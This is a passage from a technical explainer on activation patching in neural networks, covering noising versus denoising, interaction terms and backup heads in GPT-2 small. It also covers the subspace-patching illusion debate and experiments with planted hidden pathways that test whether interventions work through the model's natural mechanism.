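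Chen and colleagues tested the classification in the language model GPT-2 small, on a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. We would expect these results if the classification is right.

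The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, which makes sense because such components can replace each other. The AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, and therefore miss parts of OR gates. Suppose a program tests edges one at a time and discards any whose removal leaves the output unchanged. It discards the first input of an OR gate that it tests and then has to keep the other, so the circuit it reports depends on the order of the search. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that circuits varied more from run to run when they used noising alone than when they combined it with denoising. The circuits found with both methods were no better at reproducing the model's answers, but removing them hurt the model's performance on the task more.

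The classification is less reliable for counting the gates of each type. If the noising list is longer than the denoising list, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues keep the lists at about the same length. The counts also depend on the search method, since one method found roughly equal numbers of the three types and another found far more ADDER edges. A gate's inputs can also interact without fitting any of the types. If the gate's outputs in the four cases are 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 1, both noising and denoising have an effect, so it may count as an ADDER even though its contrast is 0.4.

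### Noising includes an interaction term

Instead of sorting components into types, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate the gap between noising and denoising for each component. Let a be the normal input, a' the altered one, and M the component. Y(a, M(a')) is the output on the normal input when M's activity comes from the altered run. Denoising measures

Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a'),

which they call the pure indirect effect. Noising measures

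Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')).

Subtracting the pure effect from the noising effect leaves

INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').

Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction contrast (INT). The two factors in INT are the state of the patched component and the state of the rest of the network.

| | Rest of the network altered | Rest of the network normal |
|---|---|---|
| Component altered | Y(a') | Y(a, M(a')) |
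| Component normal | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a) |

A transformer always has such a "rest" because its running total carries information around every component to later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this route the bypass.

These two factors need not correspond to two meaningful features. Suppose the normal input is a red square and the altered one is a blue square. If two components both carry the colour and either is enough for a "yes", then patching one of them gives INT = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1. This is an interaction between two copies of the same feature, not between red and square. INT equals the contrast for red and square only if the researcher changes both features, the component carries exactly one of them, and the bypass carries exactly the other. She needs separate evidence for each condition.

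Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the terms for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary-and-John task. The altered prompts contained three unrelated names. The output is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Denoising (pure effect) | INT | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the correct name to the output | +2.575 | -2.281 | +0.294 |
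| 9.6 | Copies the correct name to the output | +1.085 | -1.558 | -0.473 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 8.6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | -0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads in denoising but only the twelfth largest in noising. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign, since restoring its activity in an altered run helps the model, and so does removing it from a normal run. Head 5.5 has almost no effect in denoising but the second largest in noising. Its signal about a repeated name is presumably of little use in an altered prompt, where no name is repeated and neither Mary nor John is available to copy.

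Either method alone would therefore miss important heads. Nine of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit detect the repetition or pass on information about it. All nine rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one does by denoising.

### Close counterfactuals can hide interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that INT can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

- how far the change of input moves the component's activity;
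- how far it moves the bypass;
- the greatest curvature of the later layers between the four states.

Curvature here means how quickly the slope of the output changes. The component's effect depends on the output's slope in the component's direction, and moving the bypass can change that slope only if the later layers are curved. If they have no curvature over the relevant region, the component has the same effect wherever the bypass is, and INT is zero at any distance. INT is also zero if the change of input moves only the component or only the bypass.

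Suppose the later layers multiply the component's value by the bypass's value. If each moves from 1 to 1.1, the four outputs are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.21, so INT is 0.01, a tenth of the pure effect (0.1). If each moves from 1 to 3, the outputs are 1, 3, 3 and 9, so INT is 4, twice the pure effect (2). The network does the same multiplication both times, but the researcher could easily overlook the interaction when the values change less.

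The same thing happens in language models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by noising and by denoising, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Change to the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word between singular and plural | 0.996 |
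| Mary-and-John task | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Mary-and-John task | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Mary-and-John task | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

The middle two rows are the most informative because they use the same model and task. Swapping the names keeps a repeated name in the prompt, so much of the network's activity stays the same. With this alteration, head 5.5 and the three other heads of its type all rank outside the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 ranks second when the altered prompt has three unrelated names. Noising and denoising can agree on closely matched prompts even when the components don't act independently.

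Closely matched prompts are still useful for finding what a component tracks. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring a network and a wide range of changes for confirming a proposed circuit. Testing claims about combinations requires the wide range, because a small change may not move the components far enough for their interaction to appear.

Some benchmarks fail to reveal interactions for a different reason. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the parameters of a transformer, and researchers use these compiled programs to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the running total, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can therefore differ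 from zero only if an operation uses both the patched variable and something else that the change of input affects, such as when it compares two counts.

On those 99 programs, noising and denoising are practically interchangeable, so a method that uses only one of them could score well on the benchmark and still miss important parts of a trained language model. Testing for this weakness requires programs with interactions, and input pairs that reveal them.

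### Patching two components together

INT describes how a component interacts with everything else at once. A researcher can test whether two particular components interact by noising each one separately and then both together. The cross term is the effect of noising both minus the sum of the effects of noising each alone.

| Gate | Noising A | Noising B | Sum | Noising both | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
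| AND | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | -1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Adding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In an AND gate, removing either input causes the full loss, so adding the two single effects counts that loss twice. In an OR gate, there is no loss until both inputs are removed. The cross term has the opposite sign from the interaction contrast because it measures losses instead of outputs, so a positive cross term suggests OR rather than AND.

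Two components can produce a negative cross term without forming an AND gate. Suppose A passes a single feature to B, and B passes it to the output. Noising A, B or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, the same results as for an AND gate, although the chain carries only one feature. Denoising can distinguish the two, because restoring either component restores the chain's output, while restoring only one input of an AND gate has no effect.

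Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative cross terms for all 36 pairings of a head that steers the copying heads with a head that supplies information about the repetition. They interpret the negative terms as serial dependencies, in which the steering heads depend on the earlier heads' output.

Positive cross terms also have more than one explanation. Head 10.7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, and removing it raises the score by 1.25. If head 8.6 has already been removed, removing 10.7 raises the score by only 0.62. The cross term is about +0.63 because head 10.7 does less harm without 8.6's influence, not because the two heads are substitutes for each other.

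In another task, GPT-2 small must complete a date range such as "from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year. Here Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every word position separately. Removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891, but removing both together lowered it by 1.107. The two blocks partly compensate for each other, so adding their separate effects understates their joint effect by about a fifth.

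Groups of components can interact even more strongly. In the Mary-and-John task, removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. No single number can describe what the other 118 heads contribute, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. They help when it is, since removing them alone lowered the score by 1.44, but they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

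Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three components is sufficient, removing one or two has no effect, so all the pairwise cross terms are zero. Only removing all three reveals the redundancy. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the number keeps growing with larger groups, so researchers need some idea of which components to remove together.

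A cross term between components is evidence about a combination of features only if the researcher knows which feature each component carries. Mueller, Lee and colleagues came closer to this in their steering experiments, where they changed features matched to science and positive sentiment. They found that the effects of changing each feature separately added up to the effect of changing both together.

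### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues found a real case of redundancy while checking their circuit. They removed all three heads that copy the correct name, called name movers, and expected the model to fail. The score fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They selected the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the output after the removal and named them backup name movers.

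Heimersheim and Nanda compare backups to an OR gate that loses some of the signal. Suppose a head adds X to a logit, and its backup adds 0.7X when the head is missing. Noising the head then lowers the logit by only 0.3X, so the head's effect is still detectable, but the head looks much less important than it is.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout may encourage such backups to develop, as Wang and colleagues suspected, but it can't fully explain them.

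Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the hand-over in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers reduced the model's score of 2.57 by 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping the score up, Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal activity after removing the name movers, and the score fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

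Philosophers call this arrangement preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption because the main heads keep them from having much effect. The two stones in his example hit the bottle at the same moment, so its breaking is overdetermined. If one stone had arrived first, it would have preempted the other. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he thought that the effects of several causes of the same output would usually add up instead. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported a year later may be examples, although they were found in a small model, GPT-2 small, and their classification depends on the cut-offs.

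With preemption, researchers can search for backup components by removing the components they already know and seeing which others become important. Gong and colleagues' method does this by comparing each head's effect before and after the name movers are removed. The change equals the sum of all the interactions that link the head to the removed group. The method ranked a random backup head above a random other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The method therefore detects heads that back up the name movers specifically, rather than heads that respond to any damage.

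When an effect is overdetermined, the researcher may not know of a component to start from. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones, and Heimersheim and Nanda's OR example shows why this works. But ordinary denoising would miss a backup that is completely inactive in the normal run, because the activity saved from that run would have no effect. The researcher would have to use activity from a run in which the main component was missing, or choose the activity herself. GPT-2's backups are not completely inactive, and the four that behave most like name movers have pure effects between 0.08 and 0.48.

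Heads called "backup" also behave quite differently from one another. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, three of those four heads had almost the same effect as before. Head 10.2 became much more useful, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. These two heads account for roughly four-fifths of the total of the eight cross terms with the name movers, which is about 1.06. INT is close to zero for both heads and does not reveal these changes, because it does not identify which components a head interacts with.

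The result also depends on what replaces a component's activity. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) lists heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as having almost no effect when patched one at a time, although they contribute in pairs. It replaced each head's activity with an average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used activity from an altered prompt and found that removing 4.11 alone lowered the score by 0.45, the seventh-largest effect of any head. Anyone reporting that a component matters only in combination should therefore specify what replaced its activity.

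## When patching creates a state the network never enters by itself, what does the result show?

When a researcher patches the activity for "red" from a run on a red square into a run on a blue circle, the patched activity and the activity for "circle" both occur in normal runs. But if the shape classifier learned only from blue circles and red squares, the combination of "red" and "circle" is new, and the network may never enter that state by itself.

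Drawing a red circle is a milder change than patching because every layer computes its own response to the picture, so the resulting internal states are ones that a picture can produce. Patching may create a state that no picture produces. The later layers still turn that state into an output, but they may process it in a way that they never process any input.

### Patching stays natural only where mixed cases already occur

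Grant and colleagues prove that the problem is hard to avoid. In their simplest example, a layer has two units, and its natural states fill a disc of radius r. Two of these states lie on the edge of the disc, at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is √2 × r, or about 1.41r, from the centre.

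Swapping coordinates between natural states can lead outside the natural region unless the region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property.

Suppose one unit of the shape classifier encodes "red" and another encodes "square". The training pictures produce only the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), so swapping a coordinate between them creates two new states, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the training pictures had also included red circles and blue squares, all four states would occur naturally and swapping would create no new ones. Patching is therefore guaranteed to produce natural states only when the mixed cases already occur, and researchers need it least in those cases.

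Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two classes to an activation from one of them.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with their reconstruction of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in activation space along which patching produces a desired change in the output. It adjusts the direction by gradient descent and leaves the network's parameters alone.

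For each method, Grant and colleagues compared the altered states with the natural states they were meant to imitate. They measured the divergence with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud have to travel to turn it into the other. All three methods produced more divergence than a comparison of natural states with each other. The autoencoder's states diverged even though no feature had been changed, because its reconstructions are imperfect. Grant and colleagues add that these measurements don't show that any of the methods gives wrong answers.

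### Divergence that leaves the behaviour unchanged

Some divergence from the network's natural states is harmless. In an example from Grant and colleagues, two internal variables rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the sign of the second. Suppose both variables are 1 for small shapes and 3 for large ones. Patching the second variable from a small shape into a large one gives the pair (3, 1), which no natural input produces. The output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive. The result correctly indicates that the exact size of the second variable doesn't matter here.

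Divergence is also harmless if the next layer cancels it. Suppose the next layer subtracts one unit from another. Adding 5 to both units takes the network far from its natural states but doesn't change that layer's output. Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless for a claim about the layer as a whole if it lies in the layer's null space, the set of changes, like this one, that the layer turns into zero. It can still spoil a claim about one of the connections, because each unit now passes on a different number than before.

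### The expected answer through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They show how this happens in a small network with four input numbers, p, q, r and s, and three ReLU units:

- unit 1 computes 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s - 0.5;
- unit 2 computes q - 0.5;
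- unit 3 computes p + q - r - s.

Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A.

Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B state to turn it into an A state.

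| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch gives the expected class in both cases. In case 2, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of its natural A states. In case 1, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. The fourth number was 0, so subtracting 0.5 made it negative, which never happens naturally. Unit 3 subtracts the fourth number, so the negative value raised its result above zero.

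A researcher can't tell from the output which patched state relies on the silent unit. That state gets the higher score, so a researcher who trusted the more confident answer would trust the wrong one. Both patched states are also divergent, since neither (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5) nor (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) is a natural state. Knowing that a state is unnatural therefore isn't enough to determine whether the network handled it in its usual way.

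### Side effects in other contexts

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in circumstances the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues add to the same network a third possible answer, C, and a context value, v, which stands for information from elsewhere. The score for B is always 0.25. The score for A is the sum of units 1 and 2 plus half of unit 3, and the score for C is unit 3 plus v minus 1.

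After the patch in case 1, unit 3 is at 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores v - 0.5. A ties with B, and the network resolves ties in favour of A. The intervention appears to work as long as v is below 0.75, but above that the answer changes to C. On natural inputs unit 3 is at zero, so C wins only if v exceeds 1.25. When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network therefore answers C, which neither the natural A states nor the natural B states would produce.

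A researcher who tested only small values of v would see the intervention succeed, with no sign of a problem. Grant and colleagues call such effects dormant behavioural changes and point out that nobody can test every context. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from the states it enters by itself, and repeating the intervention in several contexts.

### Harm depends on the claim

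If an engineer claims only that adding the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5) makes the network answer A, both patched cases support her claim, at least for small v. If she claims that the network normally uses this direction to recognise class A, case 1 is no evidence, because the network never uses unit 3 for a natural A. Grant and colleagues stress that the same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another, and they offer no general method for telling harmless divergences from pernicious ones.

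Claims about combinations need particular care here, because a hidden pathway can be the very thing that the researcher is asking about. Suppose the shape classifier computes

red + square - ReLU(red - square).

The last term is zero for blue circles and red squares, so on the training pictures the classifier gives the same scores, 0 and 2, as one that only adds. Patching red into the run on a blue circle activates the last term and gives 1 - 1 = 0. Patching in square instead gives 1. The interaction contrast is therefore 2 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 1, and it comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on natural inputs.

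This contrast would mislead someone who wants to know how the classifier handles its training pictures, because on those it only adds. But it may be exactly right for someone who wants to know what the classifier would do with a red circle. She can check by drawing one and recording the activity of the patched layer. If the activity matches the patched state, the silent unit is part of how the network responds to red circles, however rare they are. If no picture produces anything like the patched state, the result describes only what the later layers would do with an input they never get. (Someone who counts only natural inputs would reject the result either way.)

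### The subspace patching illusion

A researcher who patches a whole component knows which part of the network she has changed. Many experiments instead patch a single direction in a layer, because networks often spread a feature over many units. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the network doesn't use that direction to carry the feature.

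Their toy network takes a number x and copies it to the output. In between, it has three units that hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The units have different roles:

- The first unit varies with the input, but nothing reads it. Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected.
- The second unit could affect the output, but it is always 0. They call it dormant.
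- The third unit carries x to the output.

Suppose the researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1. Replacing the third unit gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Replacing the first unit has no effect, and neither does replacing the second, which is 0 in both runs, or replacing both together.

Now suppose she patches along the direction halfway between the first two units. A state's position along this direction depends on the sum of those two units, which is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. To make up the difference of 4, the patch adds 2 to each of the two units. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and its output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

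The patch uses variation in a unit that doesn't affect the output to push the dormant second unit away from 0. The third unit still holds the old value, so the patch hasn't found where the network stores x, though it appears to have. The patched state is divergent because the patch sets the second unit to 2, a value it never takes on any input.

Grant and colleagues describe a related case in which two active units always have the same value on natural inputs. The output subtracts one from the other, so together they have no effect on it. Patching only one of them makes their values differ, which can shift the decision towards the expected answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

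Dormant directions are easier to find. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers and converts them into the 768 that it adds to the running total, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions must be disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the Mary-and-John task, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that attention heads carry this information and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in that MLP and another in the running total after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names and templates.

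They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and wrong names, as a percentage of the original difference. At 100%, the average difference is zero, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | -8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
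| Whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without the part that the name movers do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it with no path to the output is removed. Swapping the whole MLP activation, which leaves the layer in a state it reaches naturally, does not reduce the preference. By contrast, the direction in the running total keeps most of its effect and closely matches the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights can't have learned to store the positions of names, so a successful patch is only weak evidence that a layer has learned to do so.

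### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the effect as a fact about the geometry of the network's representations, which a good method should discover. Natural activity varies in many directions, and there is no reason why these should exclude the ones that the next layer ignores. A faithful direction can therefore have a disconnected part too.

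Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, -0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along the remainder alone, from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, the output rose only to 1.8, so the patch lost 80% of its effect. The direction would therefore fail the test that Makelov and colleagues use, even though it is faithful.

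The result depends on whether the remainder, which is shorter than a unit vector, is rescaled to unit length. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. They expect rescaling to make the loss of effect larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Whether one starts from the faithful or the illusory direction, the rescaled remainder points along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), and patching along it sets the output to exactly 5. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The test can't identify the faithful direction in this network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not decisive by itself. However, this network has only one output number, so every remainder points in the same direction. In GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs, the test does separate the two directions.

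Both groups also accept that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are somewhat arbitrary in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one without changing what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues reply that this wouldn't work in GPT-2, because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it.

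Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the experiments. Patching the MLP direction flipped 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets about 92% of them right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They also warn that measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct name a patch removes can exaggerate its effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters, and three like it would reverse the answer. Their argument is reasonable for the Mary-and-John task, where the original logit difference averages about 3.5, far from a tie.

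A second experiment used GPT-2 XL and facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. DAS found directions that made the model give another landmark's city, and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part of each direction. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only needs to return one memorised answer. This objection seems right, and it makes the experiment poor evidence about how DAS behaves when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones.

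The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their wording suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got almost the same accuracies, 70% in the running total and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. The groups still disagree about what a successful patch shows. The patch along the MLP direction is good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but not that GPT-2 uses it, because swapping the whole MLP activation moved the answer slightly the other way.

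### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle in a trained model because nobody knows which patches succeeded for the right reason. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) get around this by adding their own hidden pathways to language models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, including some on unmodified models for comparison.

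In one task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit becomes active only when the activity along one direction in a later layer exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set this threshold just above the highest value on any of the test prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes the activity past the threshold, the unit can change the answer.

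Liu and Chen then ran every intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. They call an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the intended answer only when the pathways are on. This gives them a known correct label for each success, which Makelov and colleagues did not have.

The first question was whether wrong-mechanism successes lie unusually far from the natural states. Each distance measure's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. Consistently very low scores would be useful, because one could reverse the ranking, but the scores fall on both sides of 0.5. Distance was better at identifying which of all the interventions, successful or not, were dominated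 by the planted pathways.

Liu and Chen suggest that the difference arises because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. Interventions that work for the wrong reason may therefore be closer to natural states than those that work for the right one. If so, a researcher can't trust a result just because her patched states look normal.

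### A test in the later layers

Their alternative looks at what happens after the patch, and they call its result the hidden-pathway contribution. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the usual range of every MLP neuron in the later layers, separately for each answer.
2. Carry out the intervention and note the answer.
3. Repeat it while holding each of those neurons within its usual range for that answer.
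4. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears, and divide this by the typical preference on natural prompts.

If the later layers don't respond to the divergence, their neurons stay in range and the result is zero. In Grant and colleagues' small network, unit 3's natural range contains only zero, so the test would set the unit to zero. The patched score would then fall from 0.5 to 0 in case 1 and stay the same in case 2.

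In three of the four families of planted pathway, at least some neurons leave their usual range. One family adds new units that are normally silent, another drives one existing neuron much harder than usual, and the third does the same to 64 existing neurons. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for these families in every model. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a check that the test works rather than as a discovery. For the silent units, holding them in their usual range is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how the labels were defined.

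The exact scores are not very stable either. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on different hardware, small numerical differences led DAS to find different directions. The test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. Liu and Chen therefore report averages over many configurations.

### Ordinary neurons in an unnatural combination

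The fourth family is the most relevant to feature combinations. Its pathway acts through 128 existing neurons, and Liu and Chen limit each of them to its usual range, so only the combination of their values is unnatural. The table gives this family's scores for three ways of detecting wrong-mechanism successes.

| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural state | Usual ranges | Natural combinations, then ranges |
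|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Pronoun | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Pronoun | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Pronoun | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pronoun | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

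Holding neurons within their usual ranges does poorly, apart from one good result in GPT-2. Grant and colleagues' result about boxes helps to explain why. A separate range for every neuron describes a box, and the natural states may fill only a small part of it. Suppose one unit represents red, another represents square, and the two features always occur together. Both units range from 0 to 1, so the state (1, 0) passes a check of either unit. Swapping coordinates between natural states always produces a state inside the box, so every mixed case would pass a range check on the patched layer itself, including those that no input produces.

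The last column shows a stricter version. It replaces each later layer's activity with the closest match that the variation among 30 similar natural states allows, then applies the ranges. This version can detect odd combinations, and it helped in the Pythia models and on one of Qwen's tasks. On the pronoun task it stayed close to chance in GPT-2 and Qwen, and Liu and Chen describe the problem as open.

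Even a perfect version of Liu and Chen's test would not settle every question about combinations. It would flag any response that relies on activity absent from natural runs, which could include a network's genuine response to the first red circle it sees. Liu and Chen designed the test for claims about the mechanism a model uses on natural inputs. They note that out-of-range activity may be acceptable for other claims, such as that a direction is sufficient to control the output.

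### Searches that find the shortcut

The type of intervention also matters. Swapping whole activations involves no search, but DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways from the three easier families, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. They attribute GPT-2's low share to the strength of its own signal on that task.

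They then prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, so any success probably had to come from something else. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this restricted search still produced the intended answer in 12% to 26% of cases for the three easier families, and all of these successes relied mainly on planted pathways. Someone who saw only the success rate might have reported that the model stores the feature in a second place.

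These percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. They set the strength so that going one standard deviation past the threshold shifts the logit difference by about 3, which is enough to change many answers. The experiment shows that a search will exploit a convenient hidden pathway if one exists, but not how often training creates one.

### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for naturally occurring pathways by applying the range test to the same four models without any additions. They counted the successful interventions whose effect fell by more than a typical natural preference when the later neurons had to stay in their usual ranges. For swaps of whole activations, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of the successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

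The restricted search also mostly succeeded without relying on out-of-range activity. In Pythia-6.9B, it excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction found by ordinary DAS, and none of its 2,232 successes across three tasks depended on such activity. This is probably because the model spreads the genuine signal over more directions than the search excluded. A successful restricted search therefore doesn't prove that a hidden pathway exists either.

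Qwen was the exception, with 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes on the agreement task (about 32%) depending on out-of-range activity. When four main directions were excluded instead of one, the figure was 47 of 155 (about 30%). All of these cases occurred when Liu and Chen patched the last word of the prompt. The patch drove neurons that are active on natural prompts beyond their usual range, and none of the cases relied on normally silent neurons.

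Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no switch to turn off a pathway that nobody planted. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, as GPT-2's backup heads do when other heads are missing, so the test can overstate how much a decision depended on out-of-range activity. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. The usual ranges come from a few sentence templates, so a neuron that exceeds its range might reach the same value on ordinary text.

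Liu and Chen tested how much the low figures for the other interventions can show by applying the same count to the models with planted pathways. It detected between 80% and 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unnatural. A rate near zero in an unmodified model is therefore good evidence that its patched neurons were not far out of range, but almost no evidence of whether the patches relied on combinations of activity that the model never produces by itself.

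## Can tests be kept natural without losing the combinations of interest?

When a researcher tries to separate "red" from "square" inside a network, patching too much activity changes both features together, while patching one feature alone may create a state that no input produces. Avoiding one of these problems often makes the other worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists both among the main risks of patching experiments.

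### Mixed cases found in the data

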